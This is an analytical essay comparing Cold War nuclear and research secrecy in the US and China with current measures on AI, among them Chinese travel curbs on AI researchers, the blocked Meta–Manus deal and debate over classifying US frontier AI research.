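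The Corson report recommended "security by accomplishment", meaning that the United States should stay ahead by doing better research. It thought that the government should leave most university research unrestricted and classify the small part that was clearly dangerous. Between these, it allowed for a narrow grey area of work that met all of four conditions:

- The technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
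- It had direct military uses.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or other countries with the knowledge also protected it.

Even there, the panel proposed mild limits written into research contracts. An agency could have 60 days to comment on a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish. The government could also exclude citizens of certain countries from taking part directly in the project.

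President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) covers federally funded "fundamental research", which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control of such research at a university or laboratory, the government should classify it. Unless the research is classified, agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

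The policy was an important victory for universities because it made it harder for officials to impose informal secrecy on unclassified work. The George W. Bush administration confirmed it in November 2001, when fear of terrorism might have led the administration to reverse it.

But the directive is weaker than supporters sometimes suggest. Its exception for statutes allows export controls and the rules on restricted data. NSDD-189 also excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it offers little protection to a company that develops a product with private money. And because it is a presidential directive, not a law, a later president can replace it without Congress.

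### What secrecy protected and what it cost

The Manhattan Project was the most ambitious attempt at secrecy in American science, but the Soviet Union had several spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on information about the same design, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied rougher sketches. All three were authorized to work there, so guards and censors could do little to keep secrets from them.

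Sharing less information between groups might have limited the damage, but it would also have slowed the project. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that its scientists discuss problems with colleagues in other groups. These discussions helped them design the bomb quickly, but also gave Fuchs a much broader view of the project than his own calculations required.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. In 1951 a congressional committee estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, and the historian David Holloway later estimated one to two years. The gain was probably not much larger, because the programme also needed uranium, reactors and factories, which stolen drawings could not replace. If these estimates are right, perfect security at Los Alamos would have prolonged the American monopoly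 by a year or two. That would have been valuable, but it would not have stopped a determined state with good physicists from building a bomb.

Secrecy even helped the Soviet programme begin. Early in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American nuclear scientists had stopped publishing. He correctly inferred that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a uranium bomb. By the end of the year, Igor Kurchatov had agreed to lead a Soviet project. (Soviet spies had also reported on the British programme, so Flyorov's letter was not the only warning.)

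The evidence on patents is better. The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,200 inventions placed under secrecy orders in the Second World War, nearly all of which the government released soon after the war. He found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but that they also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones, and made it harder for companies to sell the results.

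Security rules can also drive away the scientists who make discoveries. Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised the military during World War II and went to Germany in 1945 to interview Nazi rocket engineers. In June 1950 the government revoked his clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to a Communist group in the 1930s. Qian denied this, and nobody ever proved he was a spy.

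Qian could not continue much of his work, so he decided to return to China. Customs officers seized his papers before he could leave, and the authorities detained him for about two weeks. For the next five years, the government tried to expel him as a Communist but also kept him from leaving because of what he knew. It let him go in September 1955, around the time China released captured American airmen. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

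Qian took charge of China's new missile research academy in 1956. It is hard to say how much time he saved China, because the Soviet Union supplied missiles and drawings in the late 1950s and China had other scientists trained abroad. But Qian had seen how a large rocket programme works and could train and organise the engineers, and seizing his papers could not prevent that. In October 1966, eleven years after he left California, China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

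## Chinese secrecy, from the nuclear programme to limits on AI researchers' travel

The Chinese government hid the people in the weapons programme that Qian Xuesen joined, as well as its designs. In 1958 it moved more than a thousand herding families off a high grassland in Qinghai province and began building Factory 221, where China developed its first atomic and hydrogen bombs. Outsiders knew the site as the Qinghai Mining Area, and staff could not tell their relatives what they did there. In 1987 the government decided to close the factory, but it did not announce this until 1995. The missile programme's test base in the Gobi Desert was publicly named after Jiuquan, a city about 200 kilometres away.

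In 1961 officials asked Yu Min, a physicist who had published on atomic nuclei, to work on the hydrogen bomb. He became one of its main designers, but the government kept his role secret until 1988, 21 years after the bomb's first full test. Wang Ganchang, who had helped discover a subatomic particle at a Soviet laboratory, worked on China's nuclear weapons for 17 years under the name Wang Jing.

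China could not hide its largest nuclear facilities from American satellites, which photographed the test site. Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced in September 1964 that China might soon test a bomb, and it did on 16 October. The photographs could not show who had designed the bomb or how it worked.

Yu and Wang worked for the state, which chose their research, owned the results and was the only customer. DeepSeek's researchers work for a private company that wants users and a good reputation. They put their names to the paper on its R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, and anyone can download the weights. To hide this work as it hid Yu's and Wang's, the government would have to stop the lab from doing much of what made it successful.

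### What the State Secrets Law covers

China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the revision took effect that May. The law defines state secrets as matters that affect national security and interests, that officials have classified by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. Science and technology is one of the fields it lists. Unlike American classification rules, this definition does not depend on whether the government owns or controls the information.

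The law has three levels of secrecy. Central and provincial bodies, and organisations they authorise, can classify information at every level, while city-level bodies can use only the lower two. Within each organisation, the head and people the head designates make these decisions. A private AI lab can't classify its research just because the research is valuable, though the lab can come under the law by taking on secret government work.

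The 2024 revision also added "work secrets", which are matters that a government body, or another organisation that handles state secrets, produces or obtains in its work. They are not state secrets, but disclosing them would have "certain adverse effects". A regulator's notes on a meeting with DeepSeek could qualify, as could technical details that DeepSeek gave the regulator. The category is vague and gives officials a reason to say little about how they supervise labs.

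People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad. After leaving such a job, they go through a cooling-off period that restricts where they can work and whether they can leave the country. They must still keep the secrets after that period ends. But an engineer who has only trained a commercial chatbot would not normally have had access to state secrets, so this law is a poor explanation for the recent limits on AI researchers, unless officials have classified some of the labs' work without saying so.

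China has a counterpart to American secrecy orders. Anyone who wants a foreign patent on an invention made in China must first submit it for a secrecy review. As in the United States, a lab that publishes its method without seeking a patent avoids this review.

### Reports of travel limits

Almost everything known about travel limits on private AI researchers comes from unnamed sources. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had been told to hand in their passports. The same year, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

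The limits had become stricter by May 2026, when Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that some leading AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. Before that, some engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission. Beijing has long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state firms, so the main change was in whom it restricted. Bloomberg also reported that officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer.

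It is unclear how many people need permission. Neither company nor the industry ministry commented. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Bloomberg for the claim that researchers at several firms must surrender their passports, but Bloomberg's article describes that practice only at state-owned companies. I therefore consider the approval requirement fairly well supported, but passport collection beyond state-owned companies uncertain.

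### The Manus order

By contrast, the government publicly announced its intervention against Manus, a company founded in Beijing that makes an AI agent for tasks such as coding and market research. Manus has no model of its own and runs its agent on Western ones (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). In July 2025 it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, and on 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal reportedly worth about $2 billion.

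In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and outbound investment. The Financial Times later reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

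The announcement was one sentence long and gave no reasons beyond "laws and regulations". The law firm O'Melveny notes that the announcement referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which suggests that officials were disregarding Manus's registration in Singapore. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this approach "substance over form". He thinks officials probably objected to the transfer of technology, data and talent developed in China, and to what looked like an attempt to escape Chinese rules by moving abroad.

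Many lawyers had expected Beijing to use export controls, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026). Instead it used its security review of foreign investment, in force since 2021. The review may have been easier to use because it can consider the business as a whole, while an export-control case would normally require officials to identify a controlled technology.

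Meta said that its purchase of Manus, a Singaporean company, had complied with the law, but it obeyed Beijing's order to undo the deal. By June it had blocked Manus from its data systems and told staff to stop using the product, while the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. In August Manus said it would be independent again, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). If the report that the founders could not leave China is right, that probably helped Beijing enforce its order. Meta also had revenue at stake, since it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

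### The exit-entry rules

On 31 July 2026 the State Council published a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets the Commerce Ministry and other central departments stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The regulation, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), does not limit how long such a ban can last, though the same article caps two other kinds of exit ban at three years.

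Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban meant to protect sensitive technology could easily fall under this exception, so the people most likely to be banned may be less able than others to contest it.

Beijing says that the regulation responds to growing travel and new risks abroad, including scams. In *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), the immigration agency told Global Times that tourism, study and business trips would not suffer. An unnamed police-university professor in the same article accused Western media of a double standard, and the newspaper pointed out that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad seriously damage national security. The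 Supreme Court upheld that power in 1981, in a case about a former CIA officer who was exposing agents. The parallel is not close, however, because Washington does not make engineers at private labs ask permission for ordinary trips.

On paper, the Chinese regulation does not do that either. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) read it as creating no new system of exit approval, and say that officials are not allowed to stop people solely because of their job or employer. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the offences are vague and that outsiders will learn how far the power extends only when officials use it.

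The regulation therefore does not explain the travel approvals Bloomberg described in May. The requirement to get approval reportedly applied to people because they were important, before they had broken any rule, and began months before the regulation took effect. The older Exit and Entry Administration Law might provide a basis, because it lets central departments stop a citizen whose departure may endanger national security. A formal basis may also be unnecessary if an employer keeps its employees' passports or a founder does not want to offend officials.

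On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to go abroad (정, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, "China tightens control of key AI and chip talent, restricting families' departures too"). Bloomberg cautioned that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether every restricted specialist's family was affected. The published article on exit bans does not mention relatives, so if the report is accurate, Chinese practice now goes well beyond it.

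### Why restrict people but publish models?

Restricting an AI engineer's travel can protect knowledge that outsiders cannot get by downloading the engineer's model. The model's weights do not reveal all the training data, the experiments that failed, or the judgement that helps a team decide what to try next. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a Singapore researcher who calls this the "tacit layer" and says it stops moving when people stop moving. A rival that hires the engineer may get help with future models as well as the existing one.

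Publishing a model's weights still gives away a great deal, and the government can't take them back. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". That same month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi's speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

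On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing models that contain restricted technology on servers abroad, but it does not cover foreigners using them online through a Chinese company's service. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, had restricted this kind of remote use.

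Six days later, an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). So Beijing seems willing to let model weights go abroad, provided officials have a chance to object.

There are several possible reasons for this combination of policies, and they lead to different predictions.

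| Possible reason | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Engineers' know-how matters more than any finished model | Travel limits tighten while open releases continue |
| Beijing wants a veto over dangerous models | Officials allow most releases but block models that are unusually good at hacking |
| Openness is useful only while China is behind | Officials stop the best labs from publishing weights as they catch up |
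| Beijing fears the flight of money and skilled people generally | Rich people and specialists outside AI face similar limits |
| Agencies are acting separately | Rules differ between companies and change without warning |

The evidence so far best fits the explanation that Beijing wants to keep know-how in China. That would explain why it cared about Manus, which had no model to protect but did have a talented team. It would also explain the reported limits on families. Relatives travelling abroad are unlikely to reveal how DeepSeek trains its models, but an engineer whose family is already abroad can more easily decide not to return.

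In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Trivium China favours the veto explanation. It thinks Beijing saw Washington controlling the release of tools such as Mythos and wanted a similar power. The October registration fits this too, and the two explanations are compatible. The best test would be whether officials let a lab publish the weights of a Chinese model with hacking abilities close to those of Mythos. If they do, they probably care much less about dangerous capabilities than their American counterparts do.

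It is too early to say whether openness is temporary. Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West's access* (2026) interprets the July talks as a sign that China now thinks it has an advantage worth protecting. But DeepSeek's registration came after those talks. A lab might also stop publishing weights to earn more from a closed model, as Alibaba has done with some of its largest models, so closure alone would not prove a government order.

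The law professor Henry Gao thinks the exit rules reflect worry about a weak economy and money leaving the country (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*). That may help explain the general regulation, which also tightens supervision of agents who arrange visas and residence abroad, but it doesn't explain why officials would single out AI researchers for their expertise. Poor coordination between agencies probably accounts for some of the confusion, but the Manus order and the travel limits both keep people and companies within Beijing's reach, which suggests a common aim.

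### Is Cold War secrecy returning?

At Factory 221, the Chinese state kept knowledge secret and controlled the people who had it. Today's AI measures mostly control people rather than keep knowledge secret. Yu Min could not disclose his discoveries, while DeepSeek's researchers can publish papers under their own names but may need permission to travel abroad to present them. The Manus order likewise changed the company's ownership but did not classify its technology or stop it from serving foreign customers.

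I therefore think this is narrower than a return to Cold War secrecy, at least in what the public can see, and closer to export control applied to people and companies. The two overlap, because keeping engineers at home also slows the spread of what they know.

One sign of a return to the older kind of secrecy would be well-known researchers disappearing from papers without changing employers, as Wang Ganchang once disappeared from physics journals. Other signs would be officials classifying training methods developed with private money, or making labs move their best teams to closed sites. None of these is publicly known to have happened at a leading Chinese lab.

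Bloomberg noted that the travel limits could also push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. If officials restrict people once they become important, a young researcher who wants to stay free to travel has a good reason to leave before being noticed. Yu Min had no such choice, since no foreign company was offering him a job.

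## Would Cold War secrecy return for AI in the United States?

American AI labs already do some classified work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A return to Cold War secrecy would extend classification to the labs' main research. Officials would decide who could work on the next frontier model and what the researchers could publish, even if private investors had entirely funded the work. Since 2024, several writers have argued that this will happen or that it should.

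The argument that it is coming has four premises:

1. American officials will worry more and more about what frontier models mean for national security.
2. They will conclude that they can keep the important knowledge away from rivals.
3. Existing law will let them act, or Congress will quickly change it.
4. They will accept the cost in money, speed and people.

### Three proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays. He expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual work within a few years and to decide military competition between states. In his view, labs must protect both their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the methods that produce better models. He thought protecting the methods was more urgent, because learning them might help a rival as much as having 10 to 100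 times more computing power. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

His remedy resembles a weapons programme. Data centres would be disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, work in rooms built for handling secrets, and have much less freedom to leave. He thinks that only the government can provide this level of security, and that it will eventually insist on doing so. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site between 2026 and 2028.

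In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. These measures resemble the Manhattan Project more in their funding and urgency than in their secrecy.

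The consultancy Gladstone AI then spent a year studying how such a project might work. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and data-centre builders. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. They warned that secure data centres take years to build, so the government should start before it is sure it needs them. They left open whether the government should nationalise the labs or work through contracts, but they wanted a chain of command that would stop any one person from controlling the result.

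Interviews are a good way to learn about weak security that labs would rather not discuss. But many of the people Harris and Harris quote are anonymous, and readers cannot check the most serious claims. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, but nobody has published proof of this.

### Will officials keep getting more worried?

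There is good evidence for the first premise. Lutnick wrote in his June letter to Anthropic that the company's newest models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The June executive order assigned the NSA, an intelligence agency, to decide which models are powerful enough to need special handling. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, commenting on the White House text, said that leaving national security to the goodwill of a few companies was "untenable".

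However, the government's concern has been uneven. Lutnick lifted his controls after 18 days, and in September Trump asked the labs for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the government's AI testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A government that thought it faced an emergency would presumably spend more, though the NSA, whose budget is secret, now does some of the testing.

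Officials will probably worry more as models improve, because their concern has risen after demonstrations such as Mythos. But in June they were worried about who could *use* a finished model, which is a reason to control access. That worry becomes a reason to hide research only if officials also think rivals could use the research to build the same model.

### Can anyone contain the knowledge?

Aschenbrenner thinks Cold War secrecy would return for AI. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and he points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal those methods in an hour's conversation.

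AI is harder to contain than the atomic bomb was. A country that stole the bomb's design also needed uranium, reactors and factories. An important training method may fit in a short paper, and a model's weights fit on drives that one person can carry. A thief would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than training it required.

American secrecy also can't hide what foreigners discover and publish. Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, and several publish their models' weights and papers on their methods. The Corson panel would have restricted university research only where the United States was the sole source of the knowledge or the other countries that had it also protected it. Most AI research fails that test today. A hacking ability that only the best American models have might pass it for a few months.

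Aschenbrenner could reply that a few months matter. He argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to rush. Historians think espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme about one or two years. Officials could therefore favour secrecy even if they expected it to fail eventually.

Another objection is that, by his premises, the United States should also have had a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity spread quickly and every modern army depends on it, yet the US government mostly remained a customer. The same is broadly true of steel, jet engines and computers. The military usually keeps only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber, and leaves the underlying industry open. If a frontier model is a general input like electricity, the Pentagon can buy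 it openly and hide only the data, tools and plans it adds.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much work it takes to turn a model into a weapon. For hacking, it seems to take little as of 2026, since Mythos could find and exploit software flaws with little extra equipment. For planning a campaign or running a drone fleet, an army still has to add a great deal. AI also has a bottleneck that electricity never had, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips. A rival who steals the weights avoids that cost, which is a strong reason to guard the weights but a much weaker reason to confine every researcher to a secure site.

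### Which Cold War tools fit AI

The third premise is only partly true.

| Tool | What it could cover at an AI lab | Fit without a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders | Methods described in a patent application | Poor, because a lab can keep a method as a trade secret |
| Classification of contract work | Models, data and test results produced for the government | Good, but it does not cover privately funded research |
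| Clearances | Staff who work on classified projects | Good if the lab agrees, but they exclude most foreign staff |
| Review before publication | Papers by people who have agreed to review | Good by consent, very doubtful by force |
| Export controls | Weights, unpublished methods and foreign employees' access to them | The best fit, but disputed for remote use and useless for published work |

Google's transformer, the design behind most current language models, shows how little a secrecy order could do. Google first applied for a patent on it in May 2017 and published the paper describing it in June. To block publication, officials would have had to recognise the design's importance within about three weeks, at a time when its inventors were mainly thinking about translation.

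Ordinary classification could bring secrecy into a lab even if officials never classify the lab's own research, because the government can classify what its own testers learn about the lab's model. If the NSA shares those results with a few cleared employees, they may be unable to explain to colleagues why the model needs changing.

Export controls are the most flexible tool. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, though the Trump administration does not enforce it, according to Mayer Brown. The firm suggests that the Commerce Department could instead use a temporary category for new technologies and publish its thresholds for concern, so that labs would know whether the controls applied to them. But export rules generally do not apply to published information, so they restrict labs that keep their methods secret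 but not labs that publish them, which is an odd result if the aim is to keep knowledge from China.

Free-speech law is the main obstacle to forced review. Courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance, and a paper that explains a training method is plainly speech. *Junger* extended free-speech protection to source code. It is unsettled whether weights are protected too, and a judge might well treat billions of unreadable numbers as more like a machine than speech. The government's legal position is therefore weakest on methods, which Aschenbrenner considers the most urgent secrets to protect.

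Officials have less need to censor AI research than they had to censor cryptography in the 1970s, when the NSA faced academics who wanted to publish. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the leading AI labs had already stopped publishing their main advances, mostly to keep them from competitors.

### What Congress would have to write

AI has no equivalent of restricted data because the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information and Congress has never created a similar category for AI. When Congress passed the act in 1946, the government had paid for nuclear technology and owned almost all of it. Congress could define what was secret by referring to physical things, such as bombs and the materials that go into them. AI research has no such boundary, since the same training method can improve both a military planning system and a maths tutor.

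A new law would have to settle several questions:

- **What is secret?** Congress could use the amount of computing power, a list of methods or a model's tested abilities. Computing thresholds soon go out of date. Test results arrive only after training, which is too late for information that is supposed to be secret from birth.
- **Does the law cover privately funded work?** The 1946 act left this unclear, and a court would probably insist on plain words.
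- **What happens to knowledge that is already public or that a foreign lab finds independently?**
- **Who may work with the secret?** Companies would need permits, and the law would need a rule for foreign staff.
- **Who decides disputes, and who pays?** A judge would have to review the restrictions, and owners could demand compensation if the law destroyed the value of their research.

A narrow secrecy law would have a much better chance in court than one covering frontier research in general. It might protect only new methods of breaking widely used encryption and the weights of models with hacking ability above a set level, which would be close to the "central core" that Inman wanted to protect in 1979. But the main AI bills in Congress concern testing and release. In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration for a framework in statute that would be "public,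 durable, and technically grounded", which is nearly the opposite of a secrecy law.

### The cost, in a lab of 1,000 people

Unlike the Manhattan Project, which was publicly funded, frontier labs spend their investors' money, and they can't sell a secret model to ordinary customers. The government would have to replace that income or accept slower research. Four large technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, well over half of the US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. Two leading labs are also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, according to a court complaint by the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026), and their new shareholders would expect a return.

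Staffing might be a bigger problem. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, but give no figure. Suppose the government requires a top-secret clearance to work on a lab's next model, and the lab has 1,000 technical employees. Suppose also that 400 of them are foreign citizens of all nationalities, including 200 permanent residents.

Only US citizens can normally get a clearance. A foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, but not to top-secret material. So the 400 non-citizens, including the 200 permanent residents, would have to stop working. If a tenth of the 600 citizens refused to apply or failed the checks, the other 540 could eventually continue.

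If AI work were classified, researchers without clearances would have to wait before continuing it. According to ClearanceJobs, an initial top-secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A secret clearance takes 197 days. People with relatives abroad would probably wait longer.

The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the government's Performance Accountability Council, says about 80 per cent of people being vetted can start work on a preliminary decision, before the final one. At that rate, 432 of the 540 might be back at work within a month or two, and the other 108 would wait about eight months.

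| Assumed share of foreign citizens | US citizens | Eventually cleared | Might start early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 720 | 576 |
| 40% | 600 | 540 | 432 |
| 60% | 400 | 360 | 288 |

The figures in the last column are optimistic. The 80 per cent figure covers every kind of vetting, including vetting for low-risk jobs, and only about half of the agencies supplied data for the previous quarter. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has also found errors and gaps in official clearance statistics. The most sensitive intelligence programmes usually require a final clearance anyway.

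The clearance agency says AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But even if the investigation were instant, the other steps in getting a clearance would still take 146 days at the current average. The lab would also need a facility clearance, and the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for one.

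Export controls would be much less disruptive for the same lab. Those rules exempt permanent residents, so 800 people could keep working without a license, and the Commerce Department could license some or all of the rest. In June the department faced this choice over Anthropic's foreign employees. After two weeks, Lutnick exempted them from the controls on Mythos 5, in wording that Reddie quotes. This is the best evidence so far on the fourth premise, and it suggests that officials do not readily accept the loss of foreign staff. But it is only one case, and Lutnick said he acted because appropriate safeguards were in place.

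Aschenbrenner's secret project needs only a few hundred researchers, and the lab in the example would still have 540. That would be enough if the most important researchers are citizens. If they aren't, the president could relax the citizenship requirement without Congress, because it rests on executive orders and regulations. The Manhattan Project relied on foreigners, including Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

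Aschenbrenner also argues that a slower lab whose secrets are safe is better for the country than a fast one whose secrets are stolen. Suppose rivals copy 30 per cent of a lab's progress, leaving 70 per cent exclusive. If strict security cuts copying to 10 per cent and slows the lab by a tenth, its exclusive progress rises to 81 per cent of the original pace. If the same security slows the lab by 40 per cent because many of its researchers have gone, exclusive progress falls to 54 per cent. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore depends on the slowdown being small, which is unlikely if almost half the staff are excluded.

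### Which predictions have come true

When most officials were still talking about chatbots, Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that Washington would start to treat frontier models as a security problem. The labs have also tightened their security, partly by hiring former intelligence officers. In June the government moved against Anthropic's newest models as suddenly as Harris and Harris had predicted.

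His prediction about leaks is harder to judge. The period he gave ended in June 2026, and there is no public proof that China obtained a key American breakthrough during it. Chinese labs have stayed close behind, which he would expect if secrets were leaking. But they could also have kept up through distillation, smuggled chips and good research of their own, so their progress gives his prediction little support.

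The predictions of a state project have not come true so far, though Aschenbrenner's run to 2028. No lab is publicly known to have moved its core researchers to a secure government site, and Congress has not funded the Commission's programme. The closest equivalent is Trump's Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research. Harris and Harris also warned that China might know more about American labs than Washington did. That is less likely now that the government tests models before their release.

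### Signs that an outsider could see

| Sign | Had it appeared by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| The government classifies or withholds test results | Yes |
| The government keeps its rules for labs secret | Yes |
| Labs consult officials before disclosing dangerous findings | Yes, in the encryption case |
| Labs publish fewer papers on their methods | Yes, but this began for commercial reasons |
| Foreign staff leave or lose access | Briefly, at Anthropic in June |
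| Labs require citizenship or clearances for their main research | Not publicly known |
| Well-known researchers stop publishing without changing jobs | Not publicly known |

The clearest changes are in how much the government shares of what it knows. The June order classified the NSA's benchmark, which James Sanders of CNAS called unusual because evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results. The testing centre CAISI, recently renamed to include "Super Intelligence", has stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who told it to stop, and that the centre is expected to continue testing internally.

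The halt also hides work that Washington had reason to publicise. Senator Budd's letter asking the White House to let the centre publish cited the centre's earlier reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Withholding such reports does little to protect American secrets.

The administration has gone further with its rules for testing models before release. Protect Democracy sued for them in September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group. The White House withheld all 30 records it found, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

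One of the records is the seven-page framework itself. The government said that releasing the material could cause "grave damage to national security". Another is a draft executive order that officials identified as the record on their legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI labs naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

There is a reasonable case for withholding the names, which come from the labs' confidential customer lists and could give hackers a list of targets. The case for keeping the whole seven-page framework secret seems much weaker, since parts of it tell companies how to take part. Semafor reported that the White House had already shown the framework to a select group of technology companies, and that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had asked for its publication. A start-up that has not seen the framework may have to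 guess at rules that its larger competitors have read.

The new secrecy about AI is not yet the Cold War kind, because the government is hiding its own tests and rules while labs remain free to publish their research. The encryption findings come closer, because the labs withheld their own methods after consulting officials. That resembles the voluntary review that cryptographers accepted in 1981, except that the labs went to the government first.

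Some apparent signs of government-imposed secrecy can have other causes. A job advertisement that requires citizenship may be for a team that serves the Pentagon. Foreign researchers may leave because of visa problems or a better offer. Sanders notes that the June order covers only models that companies plan to release, which could encourage labs to keep more models for internal use. A lab that did this would look more secretive even if no official had asked it to be.

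### Why missing evidence proves little

The absence of the stronger signs is weak evidence that no secret research programme exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the government and a lab are running a small one, with perhaps 30 cleared people in an ordinary office. Such a programme might have a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice. After seeing nothing, that person should lower the estimate only to about 18 per cent.

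A large programme would be much harder to hide than a small one, partly because hundreds of researchers would suddenly stop talking to their friends. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a programme exists, and that it would have only a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice. If the observer sees no sign of one, the estimate that it exists should fall to about 5 per cent. A cover story could still help hide it, as one did for the Corona satellites.
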